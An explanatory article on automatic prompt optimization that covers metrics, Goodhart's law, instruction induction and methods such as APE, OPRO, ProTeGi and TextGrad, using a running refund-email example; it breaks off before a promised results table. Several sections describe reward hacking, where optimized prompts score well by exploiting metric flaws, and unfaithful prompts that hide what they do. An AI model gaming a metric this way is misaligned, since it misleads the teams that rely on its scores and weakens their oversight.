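# Automatic prompt optimization and the risk of specifying tasks by metric

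## What does a user hand over when a prompt is optimized automatically?

Automatic prompt optimization methods use a program, usually one that itself calls a language model, to write and revise the instructions for another language model. The program keeps the versions whose outputs score higher on a measure the user chose.

A large language model (LLM) produces text by continuing the text it receives, so a developer who builds a product on one puts the same block of text in front of every input: a description of the job, rules on format and tone, and perhaps some worked examples. This block is the prompt, and the model that uses it to do the job is the task model. The prompt affects which outputs are likely by changing the text the model continues. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. In commercial products a prompt can run to thousands of words, as Yang,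 Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Prompts Don't Say*, because it has to work for every customer.

### Why writing a prompt by hand is slow and fragile

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, logs one expert's attempt to get GPT-4 to flag "entrapment", a feeling of having no way out that predicts suicidal crisis, in posts from a Reddit support forum. He had 121 labelled posts for development. Over 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours, his best prompt reached an F1 of 0.53. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that showed entrapment, with recall, the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flagged.) That prompt contained an email about the project that he had accidentally pasted in twice. F1 fell to 0.45 when he removed the duplicate, and also when he kept it but replaced the names in the email with random ones. Repeat runs of the same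 prompt differed by up to 0.04, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the drops, and he had no other explanation.

Such sensitivity is common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between worked examples. The 76-point figure comes from models several generations old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, though the review maintains that the effect does not vanish with scale.

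People also fail to notice when their revisions aren't helping. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 participants to have an LLM sort tweets into five grades of sentiment, revising their prompts as they went, with no correct labels to check against. At the end, the participants labelled tweets by hand. Measured against their own labels, only 9 of the 20 had improved after four or more rounds. This is probably the best argument for using a score, because someone who works by wording and impression may be moving away from their own judgement.

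### The objective

Once there is a score, the search can run by itself. Write M(p, x) for the output that the task model M produces from prompt p and input x, and m(x, M(p, x)) for the score that the metric m assigns to that output. Where a correct answer exists, it comes attached to x. The aim is to find

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,m(x, M(p, x))\,]$$

that is, the prompt with the highest average score over D, the inputs that the product will meet. Nobody has all of D, so in practice the optimizer averages over a sample. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, states the objective in essentially this form and adds a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the task model on one input, together with its score.

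The plainest procedure that fits the formula is the generate-and-select loop that Chen studies:

1. Draw a few examples at random from the data.
2. Ask a language model to write a prompt that suits them.
3. Run the task model under that prompt on a fixed set of other examples and average the scores.
4. Keep the new prompt if it beats the best one so far, and start again.

More elaborate optimizers differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate prompt. In one of Chen's settings, the optimizer ran for 20 rounds, each using one call to write a prompt and 50 to score it. It therefore applied the metric to 1,000 outputs that the user did not have to read.

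The examples are usually split into a training set for proposing prompts, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set for measuring the chosen prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Its optimizer collected the training examples that the current prompt got wrong, asked a model for revisions, picked the revision with the best validation accuracy, and used the test set only after the choice was final. If test examples influenced the choice, the test score would overstate the prompt's performance.

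### What moves from the words to the score

In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), the user supplies a starting prompt, training and validation examples, and a metric. The method replaces the current prompt with a rewrite when the validation score goes up, without checking the rewrite against what the user originally wrote. A sentence that the user thought essential can disappear if a version without it scores higher. The metric therefore becomes part of the specification and takes precedence over the starting prompt where the two conflict.

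Yang and colleagues built an optimizer that clearly shows the transfer. It searches for the best combination of output requirements to state in the prompt and leaves the others out. On average it dropped 52.8% of the requirements from the prompt, and 57.9% of those that came from developers' own prompts. Accuracy over all the requirements still rose by 3.8%, and the prompts were more than 40% shorter. This worked because the metric still measured every requirement, including the dropped ones. If the metric had covered only half of them, nothing in the search would have protected the rest.

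### A metric for refund emails

Suppose a support team wants good replies to customers who ask for refunds. The team collects 200 past emails and labels each with the policy clause that applies. Its starting prompt is an instruction to answer politely and helpfully, followed by the policy text. Its metric, which a short script can compute, gives a reply 1 if it cites the labeled clause and stays under 120 words, and 0 otherwise.

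The metric captures two things the team does care about. A reply that cites the wrong clause misinforms the customer, and many customers will not finish a long one. It leaves out at least the following:

- whether the reply applies the clause correctly, since it may cite the 30-day rule and then refuse a customer who wrote on day 12
- whether the amount and the date of the refund are right
- whether the reply answers anything else the customer asked
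- whether it promises something that the company cannot do
- whether it is polite, which the starting prompt requested and the metric does not measure.

The metric gives full marks to "Clause 4.2 applies to your order" and none to a courteous 125-word reply that settles everything. The second reply is closer to the team's intent, meaning what the team would endorse as a good reply on reflection, including what it never wrote down.

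The team could add an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, to rate courtesy from 1 to 10. The score would then include courtesy, along with anything the judge mistakes for it. Judges can be quite accurate; Yang and colleagues found 95.6% agreement between their judge and human verdicts on a sample. But Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge may agree with people on ordinary outputs and still make a small class of mistakes too rare to show in the agreement figure, and that optimization then makes the outputs that trigger those mistakes more common.

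### Three ways to miss the intent

**Overfitting** is a gain on the examples used for optimization that does not carry over to new inputs scored by the same metric. If most of the 200 emails concern shoes, a prompt that recommends clause 4.2 in doubtful cases will do well on them but badly when customers start returning headphones. The test set exposes overfitting because it contains emails that were not used for optimization.

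**A misspecified metric** ranks some outputs differently from what the user intended, and collecting more examples does not fix this. The curt reply about clause 4.2 earns full marks on 200 emails and would earn them on 20,000. A metric can score every output wrongly and do no harm if it still ranks them correctly, as in Wahi's example of a metric that adds the same constant to each output's true worth. The suicide-risk study in *The Prompt Report* had a harmful case. Its metric, F1, weighs precision and recall equally, although failing to flag a person at risk is far worse than a false alarm. The engineer, working by hand without an optimizer, also told the model to flag only explicit statements of entrapment. This eventually led to a higher F1, but clinical experts who had looked at the posts found that entrapment is often implicit. Automation does not always make a poor metric worse. When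 the team later ran DSPy, a framework that optimizes prompts automatically for a target metric, the resulting prompt left out that instruction and did much better than the engineer's on 100 held-out posts, with a recall of 0.952. (It ran on a different version of GPT-4, so part of the gap may be due to the model.)

**An unfaithful prompt** is one whose text does not describe the behaviour it produces. The twice-pasted email is an example, since no reader would guess what the second copy does. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt both states a task and influences which task the model infers. The refund team's winning prompt might open by casting the model as a retired judge, and this might make the replies shorter, but a manager who read the prompt would learn nothing about length. Even if the replies are good, a misleading prompt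 weakens oversight, because checking the text before customers encounter it becomes less useful. Wahi observes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

These faults need different checks. Wahi notes that scoring new emails with the same judge exposes a prompt that has memorized cases, but can miss a trick that works on that judge with any email. A second judge may expose the trick, but overfitting stays hidden if that judge scores the original emails. The manager can't learn from either check whether the prompt means what it appears to mean.

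### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies his sentence to optimization in general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, where very large discrepancies are not too rare, favour the strong form. For refund replies, further optimization may only waste effort if the worst high-scoring reply is merely curt, but it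 may select disastrous replies if a few of them score highly.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in the metric instead of doing the intended task better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the term for cases in which true quality falls as the score rises. Wahi also includes cases in which quality doesn't change. The broader definition seems more useful for prompts, since a team is also misled when its score improves but its replies are no better. Neither definition requires an intention to cheat, because an optimizer can exploit the metric's errors just by keeping whatever scores well.

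Most research on reward hacking concerns reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection rather than prompt optimization. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make outputs with a higher reward more likely. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs for an input and returns the one that scores highest, without changing the weights. A trick written into a shared prompt affects every later answer to which it applies, while a trick that wins best-of-n selection spoils only one answer. But as Wahi notes, a team can read a prompt, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one.

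### How much of an intent a metric covers

Yang and colleagues tested how results change when the metric covers more of what the user wants. They took three writing tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), drew up 20 requirements for each, and ran the same optimizer with two different metrics. The first was a general judge that rated from 1 to 10 how well an output followed its prompt. With this metric, average accuracy on the requirements rose for two tasks but fell for travel advice, from 0.803 to 0.785. The second metric averaged separate checks for all 20 requirements. With it, accuracy rose on every task, to 0.811 for travel advice and from 0.835 to 0.913 for product descriptions. The comparison favours the second metric because the final evaluation used the same average of requirement checks, but it does suggest that optimization improves what the metric measures.

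Gaps in a metric do not always cause problems, because models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In the same study, the models met 41.1% of unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. But their performance on an unstated requirement varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much as on a stated one. They also did worse on requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather, and met only 22.9% of these. Optimization changes the prompt many times, so the politeness that the refund team got from its starting prompt without asking may not survive twenty rounds, and the score would not reflect the loss.

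Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met requirements 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o's rate was 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 together. A metric can include the longer list because each check runs separately on the finished output. But it can include only requirements that someone has thought of, and people's idea of a labelling task develops as they look at the model's output, as He and colleagues describe. The refund team may not discover that it has a rule for customers writing on behalf of a dead relative until it reads a reply to one.

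## Can an instruction be recovered from examples of the task?

People who can't list all their rules can often give examples of good work. The refund team may never have written down how it treats orders paid for with a gift card, but the replies its staff have sent follow some rule. If a language model could infer the instruction from such examples and write it out, the prompt would include rules that nobody had put into words. This is the most hopeful case for automatic prompt optimization, because the examples would show what the team wants.

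*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can infer an instruction from examples of the task. In ordinary in-context learning, a model sees a few worked examples and completes the next one, without showing the user what rule it followed. In instruction induction, the model receives five input-output pairs and must write a single instruction that would turn each input into its output. The prompt describes a friend who read an instruction and wrote an output for each of five inputs. It then lists the pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes.

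The 24 tasks were short and mostly linguistic. They included giving the first letter of a word, writing its plural, finding a rhyme, putting a sentence into the passive, adding two numbers, translating a word into German and judging whether a film review was positive. To check that five pairs were enough, the researchers also asked people to infer the instructions. On 23 of the tasks, at least four people in five wrote a correct instruction. Only two in five did so for the remaining task, naming the larger of two animals.

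### Scoring an instruction by following it

Honovich and colleagues scored the instructions in two ways. BERTScore compares an instruction with ones that people wrote for the same task, using a language model's internal representations of words. To measure execution accuracy, they gave the instruction to a model without any examples and averaged the scores of its outputs on 100 held-out inputs. A prompt optimizer tries to raise this average, with the induced instruction as the prompt.

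| Model size | GPT-3: similarity | GPT-3: execution | InstructGPT: similarity | InstructGPT: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | -7.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Babbage | 4.1 | 3.2 | -0.5 | 3.8 |
| Curie | 13.9 | 7.9 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| DaVinci (largest) | 14.6 | 6.5 | 44.4 | 43.6 |

People scored 60.0 on similarity and 66.4 on execution. The largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, reached about two thirds of human execution accuracy, and no other model reached one sixth of it. The execution test used this same InstructGPT model to carry out every instruction, which may have favoured the instructions it had written itself.

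Both measures can misjudge whether an instruction is right. Empty phrases such as "Write an output for every input" look enough like an instruction to raise the similarity score. They get low execution accuracy, but that measure also depends on how the task model responds to the wording. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", and the task model reversed the letters. For plurals, 24% of its instructions only mentioned adding an "s", but the task model often wrote the correct plural anyway, such as "lives" for "life". GPT-3's instructions for the passive voice were unrelated to the task and still scored higher than InstructGPT's, an early example of prompts that work without describing the task.

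### What later models can infer

Later studies mostly use harder tasks, so their results can't be added to the table. The closest comparison is *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which had 18 models write instructions for 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Each model saw a short phrase naming the task and three sample questions without answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.1% with only the short phrase and a request to reason step by step, and 87.9% with an induced instruction. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the induced instruction lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 59.5%. For o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.7%, too small a change to mean much with 25 questions per task. Most models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did better when they first wrote out a strategy for each sample question. Strong models can now write usable instructions, but they need them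 less, because they already reach most of their accuracy with a phrase naming a familiar task.

Unfamiliar rules are harder to infer from examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles. In each, a solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, infers the transformation and applies it to ten new grids. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so a correct answer on one grid was weak evidence that the model had inferred the rule. Closed models may well do better, since some have scored higher than humans on a related benchmark, ARC-AGI-1.

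Producing the right outputs is easier for a model than stating the rule behind them. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four models, of 24 to 72 billion parameters, on artificial concepts such as "attribute A is high and attribute B is low or medium". They gave the models 100 or 200 labelled examples of each concept and checked that only one concept fitted them. The models often predicted new labels accurately but failed to state the concept, typically naming too many attributes as relevant and allowing too many levels for each. Asking them to reason first did not reliably help, but training them on the task did. An instruction inferred from examples can therefore be wrong even when only one rule fits them.

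In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-5.4-mini often identified a rule correctly when asked but then failed to carry it out over several steps. In such a case, an optimizer that scores instructions by how well the model carries them out would underrate a correct instruction.

### Automatic Prompt Engineer

Instruction induction as Honovich and colleagues tested it takes the model's first guess. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned it into a search, which they called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It works as follows:

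1. A language model reads a few input-output pairs, usually under the same "friend" prompt, and writes a pool of candidate instructions, 50 by default.
2. The task model follows each candidate on a small random subset of the training pairs, and the metric scores its outputs.
3. APE drops the low scorers and tests the rest on fresh pairs, so that most of the computation goes to promising candidates.
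4. Optionally, a language model rewrites each surviving instruction while keeping its meaning, and the new versions go back to step 2.
5. APE scores the last few candidates on the whole training set and returns the best.

The score is normally the share of outputs that match the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried the log probability that the task model assigns to the correct answer, log P(A | ρ, Q) for instruction ρ, input Q and answer A. This measure can distinguish between two instructions even when both produce only wrong answers. But on the 24 tasks, the match rate predicted test accuracy better, so they kept it.

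When InstructGPT both proposed the instructions and performed the tasks, APE's instructions did at least as well as human ones on all 24 induction tasks. An earlier workshop version, Zhou (2022), had reported 19. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for people. On 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, APE beat the default human prompt on 13 and tied with it on 4. In some of the wins, both scores were close to random guessing. Other wins were large, such as counting objects, where the score rose from 2 to 44 on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

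The comparison on the induction tasks doesn't fully support the term "human-level." The human instructions came from the annotators in Honovich and colleagues' study, who read five examples and wrote down what they saw. Unlike APE, they couldn't try 50 wordings on InstructGPT and keep the best. That selection seems to explain much of APE's success. APE beat the single-guess method on every task, and its accuracy rose as the pool grew from 4 candidates to 128, with diminishing returns. Rewriting the selected instructions added little. The pool stopped improving after about three rounds and the top instruction usually stayed the same, so Zhou and colleagues left step 4 out by default.

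Whether the search recovered the tasks is a separate matter from its score. Many of the best instructions were exactly right, but others were not:

| What the task asks for | Best instruction APE found | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The plural of a word | Pluralize the word | 1.00 |
| All words in a sentence that start with a given letter | Find the first word that starts with the letter | 0.68 |
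| Which of two sentences is the cause | Write the sentence that comes first chronologically | 0.84 |
| The German translation of a word | Use the German cognate | 0.82 |
| A synonym | Write a synonym for each input | 0.22 |
| A rhyme | Write a function that capitalizes the first letter | 1.00 |

The synonym instruction describes its task perfectly but has the worst score in the table, because only one particular synonym counted as correct. When *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reran this task with GPT-4o, a human annotator marked the answers instead. The rhyme instruction has nothing to do with rhyming. It won because the metric ignored capital letters and counted every word as a rhyme for itself, so a model that repeated the input scored full marks. Asking for a rhyming word scored only 0.55. The winning instruction contradicts the training examples, in which "sing"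 becomes "ring", but the search required only that the resulting outputs pass the metric.

### Why cats and dogs are not enough

Even with a flawless metric, the examples may fit more than one instruction. Suppose an optimizer has two pairs, cat/cats and dog/dogs, and considers three candidates:

| Instruction | cat | dog | bus | child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "s" | cats | dogs | buss | childs |
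| Add "s", or "es" after a hissing sound | cats | dogs | buses | childs |
| Write the plural | cats | dogs | buses | children |

All three instructions get a perfect score on the two pairs. Adding bus/buses rules out the first, but only a pair such as child/children separates the second from the third. Adding more regular nouns like "cat" would not rule out any of them.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses the term "task ambiguity" for cases where the examples do not uniquely identify the task the user intended. Honovich and colleagues give an example in which "The coffee is too hot" becomes "The, too, hot". The instruction could be to list the words containing a T or the words with three letters. They found that five such pairs are usually enough to identify a simple task, but they expected more difficulty with instructions such as detailed annotation guidelines. When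 Mondorf and colleagues checked their generated puzzles by hand, they found that 6.2% had examples that were ambiguous or followed inconsistent rules.

Something still has to decide among the instructions that fit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows what. For two instructions ρ₁ and ρ₂ and a set of examples D,

$$\frac{P(\rho_1 \mid D)}{P(\rho_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \rho_1)}{P(D \mid \rho_2)} \times \frac{P(\rho_1)}{P(\rho_2)}$$

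The first fraction on the right compares how well the two instructions predict the examples. If both predict them perfectly, it equals 1 and drops out, leaving only the prior, which is how probable each instruction was before the examples were seen. A language model doesn't calculate this explicitly, but its training makes some instructions much more likely than others, which has the same effect. A perfect score therefore shows that the instruction produces what the user wants on those examples, and the model's prior determines what it produces on all other inputs.

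More examples help only if the candidate instructions give different outputs on some of them. If the candidates differ on a fraction q of inputs, n randomly chosen examples will include none of those inputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the candidates differ only on nouns with irregular plurals, and 5% of nouns have them. Five random nouns will include no irregular ones 77% of the time, and twenty will include none 36% of the time. A single deliberately chosen example, such as "child", is enough to distinguish the candidates.

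The task model's own tendencies can hide the ambiguity. InstructGPT turned "life" into "lives" when told to add an "s", so a test with child/children might also give the wrong instruction full marks. The error may appear only when the user moves the prompt to another model. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell considerably when they gave instructions selected for InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, and vice versa, though a more literal reading of the instructions is only one possible reason.

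In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied which rule models choose when several fit the demonstrations. They asked three reasoning models to solve 480 grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent colours, sorting them by their numerical codes and returning the second smallest. That rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and colour code and removing the first two, which fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test grid.

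Among correct answers, about 27% of the rules from o3 and Gemini were unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The gap between models and people is only suggestive, because the models read the grids as numbers while people saw pictures, and about 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Regardless of the human figure, the models' rules for correct answers were often not the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) makes the same point about a different rule-learning task, on which some models matched human accuracy.

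### When the prior helps and when it misleads

A model can infer an instruction from five examples only because it has a strong prior about which tasks are likely. People ask for plurals far more often than for an added "s", and a model trained on human text reflects this. The sample questions in *Strategy-Induct* had no answers, so the instructions had to come from the short phrase, the questions and the model's prior knowledge of such tasks. Relying on the prior works well for translation, sentiment analysis and most other tasks that many people have described in writing.

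An instruction is harder to recover from examples when the user wants something less common. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports tests with examples whose labels fitted two features equally well, such as the sentiment of a text and its topic. The model's bias towards one feature determined how it generalized. Changes to the prompt could steer it towards the other, but they worked best when the model had no strong bias or already favoured the intended feature, so they were less effective when correction was most needed.

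A local convention is one such case. Suppose the refund team counts its 30 days from dispatch, while most shops count from delivery, and parcels take three days to arrive. Nearly all of the 200 past emails would get the same decision under either rule, so a model that proposes "within 30 days of delivery" will score perfectly on them. It will then approve refunds that the team would refuse, and each will look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the convention.

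An unstated exception is even harder to recover, because the examples may not include it. If one customer in 500 writes on behalf of a dead relative, a random sample of 200 emails has a 67% chance of containing no such case. Even when the examples do include exceptions, models may be bad at inferring the rules behind them. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compares eight models on four games that mix ordinary rules with hidden special ones. Most of the models inferred the ordinary rules accurately, but the reasoning models did consistently worse than the non-reasoning models on the special rules. These models are more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

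Asking a second model for its interpretation is a weaker check than it sounds. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports that on puzzles with many valid solutions, models keep returning the same default, and different models often share it. The study covers only puzzles, but if the same holds for instructions, two models could agree on the delivery rule just because it is the usual one.

It is more useful to look for an input on which two plausible instructions disagree. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on games in which the player proposes cases to discover a hidden rule. None came close to optimal play, but models that tried to refute their current guess did better than those that looked for confirmation. APE does not look for new cases, since it only scores candidate instructions on the pairs it already has. An optimizer could instead ask the user about the doubtful case, and *Eliciting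 Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that language models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking informative questions. In the refund example, the question would be about a customer who writes 32 days after dispatch and 29 days after delivery. The team's answer would show whether the refund period runs from dispatch or delivery, which the other 200 emails left unclear.

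## How do optimizers search for a better prompt?

APE uses the score only to decide which instructions to discard. The model that writes the instructions never receives their scores, so if the refund team used APE, that model would get no signal that long replies lose marks. Most later methods revise prompts over many rounds and differ in how much scoring information they give the writing model. More information can make the search faster, but it also exposes more of the metric's quirks to the writing model.

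### Breeding prompts

Evolutionary optimizers keep a population of prompts and generate new ones from those that score well. In EvoPrompt, introduced in 2023, a language model writes the new prompts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested two versions of it. In the genetic version, the model combines two existing prompts (crossover) and then alters the result (mutation). In the version based on differential evolution, it first identifies where the two prompts differ and then mutates. If one refund prompt scores well because it includes an instruction to give clause numbers and another because it includes an instruction to be brief, the new prompt may include both instructions, although the model writing it has no information about why either original scored well.

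Promptbreeder, from the same year, also mutates prompts. *Goldsmith* (2026) describes Promptbreeder's search as self-referential because it also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to mutate prompts.

A model that sees only two parent prompts may not know what the task is. Yang, Wang and colleagues started EvoPrompt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." Both versions of EvoPrompt reduced accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the lack of examples, since neither prompt mentions maths. On questions about sports, where the starting prompts named the task, the differential version found improvements. The researchers were comparing EvoPrompt with their own method, so this isn't a neutral test, but their explanation is plausible.

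### Showing the model past scores

Their own method is OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting. It gives the writing model a list of earlier instructions and their scores, inside a meta-prompt (a prompt that asks for a prompt). The meta-prompt has four parts, in this order:

1. A sentence explains that the texts below have scores, and that higher scores are better.
2. The 20 best instructions so far follow, from worst to best, each with its score.
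3. Three examples from the training set show an input and its correct output, with a placeholder where the new instruction will go.
4. A final request asks for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

OPRO sends the meta-prompt eight times, scores the eight instructions it gets back, adds them to the list and repeats, by default for 200 steps. The writing model has to find the pattern in the scores by itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried this on a simple numerical problem, finding two numbers that minimize an error. When the history showed the error falling as the pair changed from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to propose (8, 4).

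On GSM8K, one run went as follows. OPRO estimated training accuracy on a fixed 3.5% of the training problems.

| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

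The last instruction also scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", a well-known instruction from earlier research. The task model was a version of Google's PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions, and each instruction was placed at the start of its answer, which may be why a short phrase had such a large effect. With text-bison, which had been trained to follow instructions, OPRO's best instruction scored 68.5% and the best existing one scored 65.6%.

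The scored history does seem to help. When the researchers asked for 50 instructions at once, with no scored history beyond the starting instruction, none beat "Let's solve the problem". OPRO had found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after trying about as many. Showing the ranked instructions without their scores also made the search worse.

But scores don't show why an instruction works or fails, and they can change abruptly with small changes in wording. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on the test set. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that instruction with the one that scored 71.8%, scored 49.4%. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions in the meta-prompt instead of random ones, with about the same results. They concluded that error cases alone didn't contain enough information for the writing model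 to identify what had gone wrong.

### Asking for a critique

ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023, uses a language model as a critic to read a batch of failures and write down what is wrong with the prompt. An editor then rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. ProTeGi keeps a small set of the best prompts so far, called a beam, and revises each of them in the next round, so one bad edit doesn't end the search.

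*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces the instructions that PE2, a similar method, gives its critic. The instructions tell the critic to "point out the problems with the current prompt based on the wrong examples", which assumes that the prompt is at fault. If a label is wrong, or the metric has rejected a good output, the critic still has to find a problem with the prompt.

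One round on the refund emails might go like this. Suppose clause 4.2 covers unwanted goods and clause 5.1 covers faulty ones. The optimizer runs the current prompt on a batch of training emails, and three replies score 0:

- A customer's headphones arrived broken, and the reply cites clause 4.2.
- A customer wants a refund and asks whether she may keep the gift box. The reply cites the right clause and answers both points, but runs to 140 words.
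- A reply explains the right rule in plain language without giving its number.

The critic receives the prompt, the emails, the replies, the correct clauses and the reason for each zero. It writes that the prompt doesn't explain how faulty goods differ from unwanted ones, doesn't ask for the clause number and sets no length limit. The editor writes three new prompts, and the optimizer scores each on 50 validation emails, with these invented results:

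| Prompt | Change | Share of replies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Current | None | 0.50 |
| A | Explains faulty and unwanted goods | 0.58 |
| B | Asks for the clause number first and at most 100 words | 0.72 |
| C | Makes both changes | 0.80 |

With a beam of two, the search keeps B and C for the next round and drops A. Prompt A corrects the only reply that would have misinformed a customer, but C includes the same correction. Under C, the reply about the gift box will pass, probably because it no longer mentions the box.

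The critic in this round received none of the replies that passed, so it had no evidence of what an edit should preserve. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Prompt Optimization* that such methods generally focus on correcting errors and neglect what could be learned from correct outputs. One remedy is to tell the optimizer which examples its last edit fixed and which it broke. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested this on a legal classification task with GPT-4o-mini. An average of 3.1 examples switched between right and wrong in each round with this information, compared with 5.2 without it. The test had only five runs per condition, and fewer switches mean a steadier search but not necessarily a better prompt.

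More feedback isn't always better, either. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites work by Darshan and Divekar, who used an optimizer of this kind to try to improve prompts for LLM judges on several criteria at once. In 6 of 10 configurations, it failed to beat the starting prompt. They attribute this to diluted feedback and to instructions that interfered with one another. The refund team could have the same problem if it asked the critic to consider clause, length, courtesy and accuracy together.

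### TextGrad and the gradient metaphor

ProTeGi calls its critiques "gradients", after the method that trains neural networks. In ordinary training, a loss L measures how bad the output ŷ is, and the gradient measures how L would change if each of the weights θ changed slightly. Because the weights affect the loss through the output, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

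The second equation moves the weights a small step, of size α, in the direction that reduces the loss.

TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, carries the analogy further. The prompt takes the place of θ, and a language model's written answers take the place of the derivatives:

1. For ∂L/∂ŷ, a model reads the output and its evaluation and describes how the output should change.
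2. For ∂L/∂θ, a model reads that description and explains how the prompt should change to produce such an output.
3. For the update, a model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

This is most useful when several model calls feed into one another. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes TextGrad as passing written feedback back through the chain. If the refund team used one prompt to choose the clause and another to write the reply, TextGrad would turn criticism of the reply into criticism of the chosen clause, and then of the prompt that chose it. In *STEVE* (2026), a later method of this type, the update request refers to the prompt as a "variable" and describes its role, so the same wording can be used for any text in the chain.

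The analogy is incomplete because nothing in the written version corresponds to α. A critique is also a model's guess about a cause, not a calculated quantity like a gradient.

### What happens when the feedback is wrong

If written feedback worked like a gradient, corrupting it should ruin the result. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025). The tasks were expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic with invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic) and logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies). Each run started from a simple default prompt and revised it ten times, using three of 30 training questions each time.

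The experiment varied four things:

- **Structure.** The optimizer either followed the three steps above or went from evaluations to a new prompt in a single call.
- **Training signal.** The evaluations contained correct answers, deliberately wrong answers or no answers.
- **Examples.** Some runs used no training questions at all. A model just rephrased the prompt, or tried to improve it from its text alone.
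- **Selection.** In "naive" runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In "validated" runs, the optimizer wrote three candidates, tested them on 50 other questions and made a replacement only if the best one beat the current prompt.

The table gives the results for naive selection, with 30 runs per condition. p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good, and "no clear difference" means p did not meet the study's significance threshold.

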